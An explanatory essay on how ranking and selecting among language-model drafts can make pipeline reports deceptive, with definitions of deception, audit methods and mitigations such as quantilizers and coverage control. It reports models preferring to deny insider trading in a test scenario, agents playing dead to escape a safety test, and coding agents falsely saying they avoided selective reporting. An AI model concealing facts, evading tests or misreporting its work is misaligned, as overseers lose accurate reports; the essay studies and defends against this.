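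Their example is a game between a signaller and an opponent. The signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and only it knows which. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets two points for avoiding an attack, and one point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. If the opponent attacks whenever it sees a retreat, a weak signaller gets two points for defending and one for retreating, so it defends. The opponent then acts as if the signaller were strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it has a false belief in the formal sense.

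To test for intention, suppose the opponent will never attack, whatever the signaller does. A weak signaller now gets three points for retreating and two for defending, so it retreats. It therefore defended in the original game to prevent an attack. In the formal definition, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the claim, and the deceiver does not believe the claim.

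The same test applies to the four companies. Suppose the manager will be confident about the project whatever she reads. The clarity pipeline would pick the same drafts, since its score never depended on her confidence. If the simulated manager is also guaranteed to be confident, the impression pipeline would give every draft the same score and no longer favour overclaiming. By this behavioural test, it had been selecting drafts for their effect on her. A reward model trained once on managers' past reactions would keep giving overclaiming drafts high scores, so the test would not count it as selecting for that effect, even though the real manager might receive the same reports from it as from the impression pipeline.

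Sahbane and colleagues also limit the definition to agents, meaning systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A program that consults a simulated manager meets this condition only in a narrow sense, and one with a fixed score does not meet it. It is therefore debatable whether the impression pipeline intends anything.

The operator who knows that the reports mislead is easier to judge, but he may not intend them to. If he keeps the evaluator because confident managers renew their contracts, he would have no reason to keep it once renewals were guaranteed, so he intends the managers' false beliefs. If he keeps it only because a replacement would be expensive, he would keep it even with guaranteed renewals, so he foresees the false beliefs without aiming at them.

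### Deception as a systematic effect

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition doesn't require the AI system to have literal beliefs or goals, because researchers disagree about whether any system has them. It excludes falsehoods a system produces by accident, such as a chatbot's confabulations.

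The clarity pipeline fits this definition because it regularly causes false beliefs by selecting for clarity instead of truth. The random pipeline does not fit, since its selection doesn't pursue any outcome. However, Park and colleagues also count a model as deceptive if it repeats common misconceptions learned from human text. A random pipeline that used such a model would pass on what they call deception without adding to it.

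*AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, defines deception more narrowly, requiring that the false beliefs lead to an outcome that benefits the system itself. A program gains nothing obvious from sending a clear report, unless a high score counts as a benefit.

### Deception as a function

Biologists need a definition of deception that covers animals without complex intentions. For example, female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. The philosopher Brian Skyrms offered an influential account of such cases in his book *Signals*, which covers learning as well as evolution (*Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*). Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, reconstruct his view as holding that the use of a signal is deceptive if the signal carries misinformation and signals of that type systematically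 benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

Skyrms measures the information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q* as

log₂ (P(*q* given *m*) / P(*q*)).

A message misinforms if it makes the actual state seem less likely or some other state more likely. Suppose the manager puts the probability that the payment module is finished at 50 per cent, and a false report raises it to 90 per cent. The report carries log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, in favour of the false possibility, and log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.3 bits, about the true one. The same false report from the random pipeline would misinform just as much. On Skyrms's account, only a difference in benefit and harm could make one report deceptive and the other not, and a program has no obvious interests of its own.

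Artiga and Paternotte reject the conditions about benefit and harm, because white lies are deceptive even though they help the listener, sometimes to the liar's own disadvantage. In their account, something is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it succeeds. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. The function of misinforming can come from natural selection or from a person's intention. A later paper, *Deception as mimicry*, refines this theory and answers objections to it.

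In the clarity pipeline, the overclaiming draft reaches the manager because it reads clearly, and her false belief is a by-product, like the thumping noise. In the impression pipeline, the draft wins because it makes the simulated manager confident, which is much closer to a misleading function. One could argue that the function is to reassure rather than to misinform, since an accurate draft would win for the same reason in a week when the module really is finished. But when the project is going badly, a draft can often reassure only by misleading, and it then wins because it misleads.

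Functions also need a history of selection. Artiga and Paternotte accept that recent selection can be enough, but a single ranking of eight drafts provides hardly any history. The account fits better when earlier winners shape later calls through prompts or training, since overclaims then recur because they worked before. Park and colleagues mention AI agents that played dead during a safety test meant to eliminate variants that replicated quickly. If variants that played dead survived because they escaped detection, the behaviour persisted because it was misleading.

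| Pipeline | Intended false belief | Systematic false belief | Function of misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | No | No |
| Clarity | No | Yes | No, a by-product |
| Impression | Debatable | Yes | Arguably |
| Impression, informed operator | Yes, if he keeps it to reassure managers | Yes | Yes, if he keeps it to reassure managers |

### The objection that it is only error

A critic could object that the random and clarity pipelines are inaccurate rather than deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte say any acceptable definition of deception must distinguish it from error. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too low misleads its owner, but nobody would call it deceptive.

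The manager is harmed just as much whether the draft won for being clear or for being reassuring. Either way, she moves engineers off the payment module and launches a product whose customers cannot pay. Park and colleagues make a similar point about risk when they write that definitional debates will be little comfort if AI behaviour spreads false beliefs across society. This harm is a persuasive reason to classify the clarity pipeline as deceptive, because its score makes the false claim more than seven times as common. It is not a reason to classify the random pipeline that way, since the false claim reaches the manager no more often than the model produces it.

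The clarity and impression pipelines may do the same harm this week, but the manager's precautions are less likely to protect her from the impression pipeline. Suppose she learns to distrust the word "finished" and asks for test results as well. The clarity evaluator will still choose clear drafts, which need not mislead her about the tests. If the company updates the simulated manager to be equally wary, the impression evaluator will favour whatever still reassures her, such as a draft that lists only the tests that passed.

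The systematic definition is therefore more useful for deciding which pipelines need fixing than for deciding how to fix them. A clearer template that always includes failing tests might fix the clarity pipeline, but with the same template the impression pipeline would still reward reassurance.

### Whether the pipeline as a whole could intend to mislead

Philosophers have asked whether a company can believe or intend something that none of its members does. In *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, Hormio (2022) cites List and Pettit for the point that a group can come to hold a view that its members do not share. Dunn, reviewing Jennifer Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups*, describes three workers deciding whether to take a pay cut to fund safety measures. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the measures would work, and the cut is bearable.

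Suppose each worker accepts two of these conditions and rejects a different one. Every condition then wins by two votes to one, so a group that votes on the conditions concludes that the cut is justified, although each worker thinks it is not. A pipeline could likewise take a majority vote among its calls on each component of the project and derive from the results a headline that appears in none of the drafts. A conclusion can therefore belong to the pipeline as a whole, but an intention to deceive requires more.

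Lackey, whom Hormio quotes, defines a group as lying if it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive about it. Lackey holds that a group can lie even when none of its members does. Dunn explains that this is because a group can authorise someone to speak, and so to lie, on its behalf, but can't authorise anyone to believe on its behalf. For example, a press officer might sincerely read out a statement that the company believes to be false.

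In a post for Oxford University Press, Lackey writes that a group lies only if it states something it believes to be false. This condition is hard to apply to a pipeline because it is hard to decide what the program believes. If the program believes whatever the winning draft contains, it can never state anything it disbelieves, so it can never lie. Lackey makes the same objection to the view that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept. For example, a tobacco company's board could not make the company honest by agreeing that cigarettes are safe.

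Dunn replies that the objection is weaker when a fixed rule, which the group cannot change at will, determines what the group believes. If a pipeline recorded a majority verdict that the payment module is unfinished, then sent a draft that describes it as finished, it would come much closer to stating something it believes to be false.

The ordinary pipeline has no such record, but it does have the rejected drafts. Hormio proposes that an organised group's honest statement must not conflict with what the group knows or what its relevant subgroups believe, unless the group can give a coherent reason. If seven drafts describe failing payment tests and the eighth describes a finished module, the program's only reason to prefer the eighth is its score. Hormio's proposal concerns corporations, governments and similar bodies, whose members hold lasting roles and form beliefs in those roles. Eight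 outputs of one model are not members in that sense, so the comparison is loose.

Another of Lackey's categories, group bullshit, fits the impression pipeline better. Hormio explains that it involves a complete disregard for the facts and does not require believing that the statement is false. An evaluator that scores only the manager's confidence does not take the facts into account.

If anyone in these examples lies, it is most likely the company with the informed operator. It has authorised the program to report on its behalf, and it meets Lackey's three conditions if it believes the claims are false but keeps the evaluator to reassure managers. The case is harder when a company never gives its evaluator the logs and never checks the winners, so it has no belief about whether they are true. *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023) argues that Lackey's account may let groups evade accusations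 of lying. Hormio's proposal is one possible response, because she also requires a group to gather evidence and form its position in good faith.

### Four mistakes in explaining a deceptive output

Even if a report is deceptive in effect, showing that a model aimed to deceive takes further evidence. Shkolnikov's September 2026 preprint names four mistakes that researchers can make here, and tests for each.

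*Deferred commitment* means treating a model's later account of a choice as evidence that it made the choice earlier. Shkolnikov told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained the same text, so no run could contain a hidden choice of its own. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had named the secret choice in advance, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9 per cent. The models' explanations also followed whichever option the sampling had picked. An investigator who asks a model why it wrote an overclaiming draft may therefore get a new explanation that had nothing to do with how the draft was produced.

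*Selection misattribution* means treating an output as the model's preference when something else picked it. In Shkolnikov's two experiments, described in the opening section, sampling or an external random selector could return a false answer even when the model preferred the true one. In a pipeline, an evaluator also selects among drafts. It may pick a draft that the model would rarely write, and sampling may have picked words in that draft that the model scored lower than the accurate alternative.

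A model can also prefer a false answer without gaining anything from misleading people. Overlooking this possibility is called *utility misattribution*. In a stock-trading scenario, a model that has traded on inside information could protect its profit by denying it, but a model that hasn't would gain nothing from a false confession. If a model is wrong equally often in both directions, its errors look like ordinary inaccuracy. Similarly, if the progress reports describe finished modules as unfinished as often as the reverse, the model is probably just misreading logs. Errors mostly in the flattering direction would be more suspicious, though success might be easier to find in the logs than failure.

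*Emergence misattribution* means assuming that a model devised a deceptive strategy itself when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it. Shkolnikov gave models the role of a trading system, the aim of keeping its profits, and a rule under which disclosing inside information would forfeit them. Telling them in one added sentence to attribute the trade to public analysis raised their preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Supplying the tactic therefore had an effect beyond that of supplying an aim and a motive. Shkolnikov did not preregister this experiment, and he does not claim that models cannot devise such tactics themselves.

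### What changed when the recipient already knew

The experiment most relevant to a model's aim varied what the recipient knew. The model played Alpha, a trading system that had received a tip about a merger and traded on it. A manager called Amy then asked Alpha whether it had received non-public information. In one version, the prompt described Amy as knowing nothing about the trade beyond Alpha's report. In the other, she had already seen the tip and knew that Alpha had received it. Disclosure did not affect profits in either version.

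A denial can hardly mislead Amy if she already knows the answer. On average, Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know the answer than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect was much larger when the question was worded so that the honest answer was "yes" (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than when it was "no" (8 points and 1 point).

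Averaging the two forms would cancel out a general lean towards "yes" or "no" if the lean was equally strong in both. But the sentence about what Amy knew also repeated that Alpha had received the tip early, and averaging would not rule out that this reminder made the truthful answer more likely whatever Amy knew. A follow-up varied which records Amy held and whether she would read the report, but it could not establish that the change in her beliefs caused the effect.

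Other results make it hard to infer a goal from behaviour. Telling Alpha to maximise returns made the models favour concealment slightly more, even when concealment would lose money. Shkolnikov calls this comparison exploratory because the models had not reliably understood the payoffs. The single-author preprint tests two open-weight models, so its figures may not carry over to larger models or to the long reports that a pipeline might rank. It is useful here mainly for its method, which changes one possible cause at a time.

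### Tests that separate selection from a model's aim

Comparing all the drafts with the selected ones can show whether selection made overclaims more common. An auditor could check every draft from 100 weeks against the logs, without knowing which were selected. If 16 of the 800 drafts overclaim but 15 of the 100 selected drafts do, selection has made overclaims far more common. If the rate is 15 per cent in both groups, selection has not raised it, and the auditor should examine the model calls. These could reveal an aim to mislead, but also a confusing log or instructions to report good news. If overclaims are common among all drafts and even more common among the selected ones, both the calls and the selection may contribute.

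A low rate of misleading drafts in the pool doesn't prove that the model never meant to mislead. A model that tried to mislead in only 2 per cent of calls, and wrote those drafts to score well, would produce the same figures as one that misread a log in 2 per cent of calls. The audit also has to cover drafts in which every statement is true but the choice of topics is one-sided. To check for this, the auditor could compare the share of on-schedule components in the winning drafts with the share in the whole pool.

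**Choosing at random among the candidates that pass** separates the effect of ranking from that of filtering. Suppose a script that checks for task numbers rejects half of the accurate drafts but none of the overclaiming ones. If 2 per cent of all drafts overclaim, about 4 per cent of those that pass will. If the top-scored draft overclaims 15 per cent of the time and a randomly chosen passing draft does so 4 per cent of the time, the filter adds about 2 percentage points and ranking adds about 11.

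Choosing a draft at random removes the effect of the evaluator's preference but not of any aim behind the drafts. If overclaims remain common, and the filter isn't responsible, the auditor should suspect the model calls that wrote the drafts. Selection and a model's own aim may both contribute if random choice lowers the rate of overclaims but leaves it well above what honest misreading would produce. The program should choose randomly from drafts it has already generated, because a model that knew about the change might write differently.

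If researchers swap the evaluator but keep the same pool of drafts, any change in the results must come from selection, as when Wachi and colleagues swapped reward models. If every evaluator selects overclaims at a high rate, the pool may contain little else, or the evaluators may all miss the same errors. At least one evaluator should therefore have access to the test logs.

A fixed pool of drafts cannot show whether the model was trying to score well with the evaluator, because the model had already written them. To test that, the company could tell the model that a fact-checker with the logs will score its work, then generate a new pool. If overclaims become rarer, the model may have been aiming for a high score, or the mention of fact-checking may have made it read the logs more carefully. If swapping evaluators changes which drafts win and the announcement changes the drafts, both selection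 and the model's own aim of scoring well may be involved.

The company could test for an aim by varying what it tells the model about the manager's knowledge. It could generate one pool of drafts after telling the model that she has the test logs and another after telling it that she doesn't, then count the false claims in each pool before ranking. If false claims are more common when the model is told she lacks the logs, the drafts depend on whether she can be misled, which is evidence of an aim. If they are equally common in both pools but more common among the winning drafts than in the pools overall, the evidence points to selection.

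Given what happened in Shkolnikov's experiment, neither prompt should repeat whether the module is finished, and the company should try several phrasings. A control prompt could mention an irrelevant document, such as last year's budget, to show how much any extra sentence changes the drafts. The auditor should count false claims, not missing details, since an honest writer may also leave out details the reader already has. The company can run the same test on the evaluator by changing only what it is told about the manager. If the evaluator scores overclaiming drafts lower when she has the logs, it is sensitive to whether she can be misled, even if the calls that write the drafts are not.

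The tests are more informative when used together. In the following invented results, the program ranks eight drafts, and the evaluator either always favours overclaiming drafts or ignores overclaiming.

| Cause | Overclaiming drafts, manager has the logs | Overclaiming drafts, manager lacks the logs | Overclaiming winners, manager lacks the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2% | 2% | 15% |
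| A model's aim alone | 2% | 15% | 15% |
| Both | 2% | 15% | 73% |

The manager receives false reports equally often whether the only cause is selection or a model's aim. An auditor could tell these cases apart with both pools, but not with only the winning reports.

Real results would rarely be this clear. A model might aim to mislead the manager regardless of what she already knows, or might behave differently if it recognises a test. If a developer has trained the model on past winners, comparing the pool with the winners may also suggest that a misleading habit originated in the calls, even though it came from an earlier evaluator's selections.

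## Pipeline designs that make the effect more or less likely

Once an auditor has traced false reports to the selection step, the easiest thing to change is the number of candidates. If a rare defect always scores highest, the chance of selecting it rises almost in proportion to the number of candidates, while the ordinary benefit of ranking grows slowly. If the company ranks four progress reports instead of eight, the chance that the manager reads the false claim about the payment module falls from 15 to 8 per cent. If quality is normally distributed and the evaluator measures it well, choosing the best of four still gives 72 per cent of the improvement from choosing the best of eight. But 8 per cent is four times the base rate, and the highest of four progress estimates is still about five points too high.

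A developer can calculate a good pool size, N, with HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues. It needs a sample of outputs that have both the evaluator's score and a trustworthy one, for example from a more expensive model. It converts the evaluator's scores into percentiles and uses the trustworthy scores to estimate quality at each percentile. N alone determines how likely the top-scoring output is to fall at each percentile, so the algorithm can estimate that output's average quality for any N without new model calls. It then finds the N at which adding candidates stops helping.

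HedgeTune looks for a single turning point, but quality can change direction more than once as the pool grows, so it is safer to plot the whole curve up to the largest feasible pool. Studying rare defects also requires a large sample. If the company checked 200 drafts against the logs, it would expect to find about four overclaims, too few to learn how its evaluator scores them.

### Choosing less strictly among the candidates

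A pipeline can also keep a large pool but choose at random from the candidates near the top. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this kind of rule for software agents in general. Her *quantilizer* picks at random from the options whose scores fall in the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that an agent that maximises a measure may do harm that the measure leaves out. Its example is an agent that trades shares to make money without regard for whether it crashes the market.

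Choosing at random from the top fraction q of outputs makes each of those outputs 1/q times as likely as it was before selection and rules out all others. A property with base rate p can therefore reach a rate of at most p/q. With q at 10 per cent, the 2 per cent of drafts that overclaim can become at most 20 per cent of the selected drafts, however many drafts the program generates. If the program made 40 drafts and chose at random among the top four, the manager would read an overclaim about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent if the program always took the best of the 40.

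Picking the best of four outputs makes any given output at most four times as likely as it would be from a single call, and so does picking at random from the top quarter of a large pool. If scores are normally distributed, the best of four averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, while a random pick from the top quarter averages 1.27. No rule with the same cap can average higher, because picking from the top quarter makes the highest-scoring outputs four times as likely and excludes the rest. However, it requires more calls.

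A quantilizer limits how much more common a bad output becomes, but it provides no way to tell bad outputs from good ones. If the company set q at 2 per cent and overclaiming drafts always scored highest, every selected draft would overclaim. The caps also multiply when a pipeline selects at every step of a chain. Three steps with q at 10 per cent could make a fully slanted chain up to 1,000 times as common.

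*Soft best-of-N* doesn't always pick the top-scoring candidate. The program picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ sets how strongly the score counts. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary ranking. If one overclaiming draft scores 9 and seven accurate drafts score 7, the program picks the overclaiming one 28 per cent of the time with λ at 0.5, 51 per cent with λ at 1 and 89 per cent with λ at 2.

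Khalaf and colleagues derive a condition for the best setting of λ, which is that score percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. If quality still rises with the score, stronger selection would help, and if it falls, the selection is already too strong.

The researchers tested tuned selection on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using small reward models trained on partly mislabelled comparisons. A larger reward model stood in for true quality. Tuning let the pipeline reach peak quality and avoid the decline that followed under harder selection. When even weak selection on the small model's score lowered true quality, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score. The researchers had a trusted score for every response, which few developers will have.

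Another proposed method, *Best-of-Poisson*, ranks a pool of drafts whose size the program draws at random each time. It has only one setting to tune and achieves almost the highest average score possible for a given shift away from the model's ordinary outputs. That advantage doesn't protect against rare defects. With an average of eight drafts, the manager would read the false payment claim 14.8 per cent of the time, compared with 14.9 per cent for a fixed pool of eight. Choosing a smaller average would lower that rate.

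### Distrusting unusually high scores

Selection can also allow for the evaluator's uncertainty by acting on a cautious estimate when the true value is uncertain, a principle called *pessimism*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much this approach can achieve. They assume that the reward model has a mean squared error of ε² on the generating model's typical outputs. They compare any selection rule with a better policy that favours good outputs, and define the *coverage coefficient* C as the average, over that policy's outputs, of how many times more likely the policy makes each output than the model does.

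They prove that for every selection rule there is a case in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

If one output in 100 is good, a policy that gives only good outputs has a C of 100. If quality is scored from 0 to 1 and the typical error ε is 0.05, the shortfall can be 0.125 or more. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary outputs may therefore be a poor guide to rare excellent ones, whatever rule the developer uses.

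Huang and colleagues show that ranking can do as well as any rule if demanding conditions hold and the number of candidates is right, but that it gets worse once that number passes a critical size. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, accepts or rejects candidates at random in a way that penalises large departures from the model's ordinary outputs. They prove that beyond a certain point, adding candidates does not make this method worse. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, ranking's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's did not fall.

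Yu and colleagues object that this method is too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers as much as bad ones. In the earlier experiments, the method had trouble beating ranking with a well-chosen N. Adam Block co-wrote both papers, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group.

Their own method, *caution*, lowers the scores of individual outputs that look unfamiliar. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its predictions tend to be worse for unusual answers, and the pipeline subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. Training the network requires example prompts but no human ratings. The penalty takes about as much compute as the score.

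| Accuracy with 512 candidates | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The network was trained only on GSM8K answers, so the other two sets tested it on unfamiliar problems. Caution did better than plain ranking on all three sets, but on the harder ones, choosing the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model did better still. Even on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points from its peak, although Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic. A more complex network that reproduced the representations more accurately made the method slightly worse, apparently because it also predicted unusual answers well.

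One of their examples suggests a limit to using the method against misleading reports. Out of 1,000 answers to a question about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong one first. With caution, that answer dropped to 996th, but it had also ignored the required format, which probably helped make it look unfamiliar. Caution would do little against a progress report that misreads one log but otherwise resembles every other report. It might even penalize an accurate draft that is unusual because it is the first to report a serious failure.

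### A bound on what selection can add

Wachi and colleagues give a general limit for pipelines that filter candidates before choosing among them. Let κ be the share of unsafe outputs among those that pass the filter. If the pipeline chose at random from the outputs that pass, it would return an unsafe one at rate κ. For any other selection rule, they prove that the rate differs from κ by at most

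√((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)),

where C is now the average factor by which the rule makes its selected outputs more likely than a random choice would. A random choice has a C of 1, so the limit is zero. Keeping C low to limit the damage is called *coverage control*.

A quantilizer has a C of 1/q. With q at 10 per cent and κ at 2 per cent, the formula allows an unsafe rate of up to 44 per cent. This is much looser than the direct cap of 20 per cent, but the formula applies to any rule whose C is known. For ranking, C is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2, so it grows with the number of candidates. At the same κ, the formula allows a rate of 100 per cent once there are about 100 candidates.

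The limit applies in both directions. If 30 per cent of the admitted outputs are unsafe and C is only 1.1, the selected outputs will be unsafe between 15.5 and 44.5 per cent of the time. A rule this close to a random choice can't do much harm, but it also can't remove most of the errors the filter let through.

Wachi and colleagues' method caps extreme scores, excludes outputs below a cut-off, and selects among the rest with a probability that rises linearly with score. In their experiment with the Beaver reward model, which often gave its highest scores to unsafe responses, this method stayed closer to the random baseline than ranking did. With Skywork, a better reward model for this purpose, the method returned an unsafe response 8.7 per cent of the time with 256 candidates, compared with 6.8 per cent for ranking. Skywork's top choices were safer than average, so selecting less strongly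 lost some of that safety benefit.

Coverage control therefore helps when the evaluator's highest scores are unreliable, but has some downside when they are reliable. The theory covers pipelines that draw independent candidates, filter them once and then choose. Wachi and colleagues suspect that self-revision and step-by-step search could amplify errors more strongly, but they did not measure this.

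### Changing what the evaluator sees

The chosen estimate is too high because the evaluator can see all eight estimates and picks the highest. If the program hides the percentages and the evaluator chooses the draft with the soundest method, luck in the figures can't influence the choice, and the chosen figure is right on average. An automated research system could likewise use validation results to choose an experiment and look at the test results only afterwards. The two AI scientist systems described earlier gave their selection step access to both validation and test results.

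Hiding results from the evaluator can make bugs harder to catch, since an absurd result is often the first sign of one. The pipeline could let the evaluator withdraw its choice after seeing the result, provided the pipeline logs every withdrawal. A draft's tone can also reveal how high its hidden estimate is. Even before any result exists, the evaluator may prefer methods that favor one conclusion. In the heart-drug case, companies could, without seeing any new results, fund researchers whose methods made the drugs look effective.

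A second check helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. In the bug-fixing example, 37.5 per cent of the fixes that pass the tests are faulty. A second check that accepted every correct fix and a tenth of the faulty ones would lower that share to 5.7 per cent. If it missed many of the same errors as the tests and accepted 80 per cent of the faulty fixes, the share would fall only to 32 per cent.

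You can't tell from average error rates how often two checks miss the same errors. Iyengar used the average accuracy of eight language-model judges to predict the benefit of asking for nine verdicts instead of one on the science questions in GPQA. The predicted gain was 10 percentage points, but the real gain was 4.8. The judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty, and when he allowed for this, the prediction fell to 4.6. A direct way to measure the overlap between two checks is to run both on a set of known errors and count how many get past both.

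A different kind of check is likely to overlap less than another model reading the same draft. For example, a short script could check the claim that the payment module is finished by looking up its latest test results. The program could also compare the drafts with one another. If each call independently makes the false claim 2 per cent of the time, at least four of eight drafts would agree on it about once in 95,000 weeks.

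Agreement among answers is much weaker evidence that they are correct when errors are common and shared. Iyengar reports that a majority vote among answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to MATH problems levelled off at about 43 per cent accuracy, although 98 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer in the pool. Mixing in candidates from a second model, Gemma-7B, raised success on MATH by only 1.6 points. The gain would have been 5 points if the two models had failed independently, but they mostly failed on the same problems.

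### Letting a second evaluator contest the claim

In the debate experiments, ranking arguments by persuasiveness helped judges who heard both sides and harmed those who heard only one. A pipeline could therefore have another call argue against the winning draft, using the same logs, and show both texts to a judge or the manager. Even when every sentence in the draft is true, so that a fact-check would find nothing wrong, the second call might quote the failing payment tests or list the five late components.

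This design needs evidence that both sides can quote, and it adds at least one call for every report. If both calls misread a confusing log in the same way, the objection will not mention the error. A call told to object may also produce weak objections to accurate reports, and a manager who sees an objection every week may stop reading them.

Showing both sides also doesn't make the picture representative. If seven drafts describe failing payment tests and one describes a finished module, showing one of each makes the question look balanced. The simulated journalist who always reported one result for each treatment slowed the policymakers' learning for a similar reason. So the manager should also learn how many drafts took each side.

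### Measuring the evaluator again when the model changes

A check can miss a larger share of mistakes when a stronger model generates the outputs, so measurements on the old model soon go out of date. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, starts with a pilot in which people or reliable tests label the outputs, typically 8 to 64 per task. It uses these labels to estimate how often the check accepts wrong outputs, then chooses the models, the number of candidates and the strictness of the check.

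On new tasks, some version of SPLIT always came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best setting in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model or always adding verdicts, fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. SPLIT requires labelling, which a company would have to repeat whenever it changed the model.

SPLIT aims for the highest share of correct answers and counts a missing answer the same as a wrong one. A company that would rather receive no report than a false one should penalize wrong answers more than missing ones before using such a method. Otherwise, the method may choose a setting that answers too often.

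### Re-testing the winner on fresh data

If the program makes a new, independent estimate for the winner after choosing it, and reports that instead of the 67 per cent, the reported figure will be right on average, because any luck that raised the first estimate does not carry over to the new one.

This works only if the program uses the new estimate whatever it turns out to be. If it repeats the whole process whenever the new estimate is disappointing, and reports the highest of five fresh estimates, the result will again be almost six points too high, because the program is now selecting among the fresh estimates too.

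Komiyama and Maehara tested re-testing as a way to catch selective reporting. They compared two standard machine-learning methods, logistic regression and gradient boosting, on 66 datasets. Gradient boosting was better on average. A simulated reporter who wanted to show the opposite published only the results from the five datasets where logistic regression did best, and the false advantage was highly significant in an ordinary statistical test. An inspector then drew five datasets at random from the full 66 and tested whether the published results were better than the new ones. The inspector detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

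The alternative is to correct the published result for the number of attempts. The inspector must then know how many datasets the reporter tried, and the correction can hide real improvements. If a reporter tries a worthless method on 30 datasets and publishes the ten best results, the method will appear to have an advantage of about 1.1 standard deviations. A corrected test has to require a larger advantage than that, whereas an ordinary test on ten datasets requires only 0.52. An honest researcher with a moderate improvement would often fail the corrected test. Komiyama and Maehara's inspector also requires a larger improvement than an ordinary test does, but in their simulations it missed fewer real improvements than the corrected test did.

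Fresh data are not always available. The company has only one project, so a new call has to read the same logs as the earlier ones. Re-testing this way guards against chance misreadings, but not against errors that the calls share. If misreadings are independent, a new call checking the payment claim will repeat the mistake only 2 per cent of the time. But the 2 per cent average might arise because the log is confusing in one week out of 25, and half of all calls misread it in those weeks. The new call would then confirm half of the false claims that reach it.

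### Limiting retries and allowing no answer

Besides a limit on attempts, a retrying pipeline needs a way to report that no candidate passed. Without such a report, the program may return the least bad candidate, and the reader will not know that the check rejected it.

Withholding doubtful answers can reduce the number of problems solved when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied an AI agent that repairs faults in real software projects, with a language model judging the repairs. When the agent had one attempt at each fault, keeping only repairs that the judge rated above 0.5 lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the judge rejected some correct repairs. SPLIT therefore used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two and a stricter one for four or more.

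Those settings suit a user who considers a missing repair as bad as a wrong one. Without the check, the agent would give the user a wrong repair for about two-thirds of the faults. A developer who installs repairs without reading them might prefer settings that let through fewer wrong repairs, even if some correct ones are lost too.

Stopping at the first accepted output saves money. In Iyengar's simulations with competition programming problems, it used 5 to 25 per cent less of the budget with about the same success rate. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. But unsolved problems are the hard ones, where false acceptances do the most damage. The public tests in these simulations rarely accepted wrong programs, so a developer with weaker tests may not get the same result.

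Missing answers can also mislead. In bad weeks the progress reports may contain more unresolved items, and the script that requires a task number for every claim may reject them more often. If the manager receives nothing in those weeks, the reports she does receive will mostly describe good weeks. When no draft passes, the program should send her a message saying so and giving the reasons.

### Recording the attempts and disclosing them

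A program can easily store every candidate, score and rejection, which makes the audits described earlier possible. The program itself should keep this record, because some coding agents said they had avoided selective reporting when repeated runs showed they had not.

The label "best of eight" does not give the manager enough information to correct the 67 per cent estimate. She also needs to know what the evaluator was selecting for and how widely the estimates varied. A useful note would tell her that the eight estimates ranged from 53 to 67 per cent and averaged 60, that only one draft described the payment module as finished, and which components the other drafts described as late. Reading the note takes less time than reading all eight drafts, but somebody has to write it, and a model that summarises the discarded drafts can also be selective about what it includes.

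Medicine offers the closest precedent for making such a record in advance. In *preregistration*, researchers write down what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they see the results. With a public registry of trials, readers can notice when a trial never appeared in a journal. They can also compare an article with the earlier entry to see whether the primary outcome was switched, as it was in some of the antidepressant articles.

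There is encouraging but limited evidence that registries worked. Journal articles about antidepressants agreed with the regulator more often after the registration rules came in, though the rules may not be the only reason. More than half of the newer drugs' negative trials still went unreported or were presented more favourably than the results justified. A registry can help correct an article only if somebody compares the two.

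A registry is easier to enforce in a pipeline than at a medical journal. The company could fix the number of drafts, the scoring instructions and the retry limit before each run, and program the pipeline to block any report whose record doesn't match. Someone could still run the program privately several times and register only the last run, so the record has to cover every call to the model, including those that people describe as tests.

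### The designs applied to the progress report

The table applies the designs to the three cases from the opening section. The evaluator always prefers the misleading draft or the highest figure, and the log check catches nine in ten false claims.

| Design | False claim about the payment module | Average error in the progress estimate | Report covers only components on schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
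| One draft, no selection | 2% | 0 points | 8% |
| Best-scored of eight | 15% | +7 points | 50% |
| Best-scored of four | 8% | +5 points | 29% |
| Random choice between the top two of eight | 8% | +6 points | 32% |
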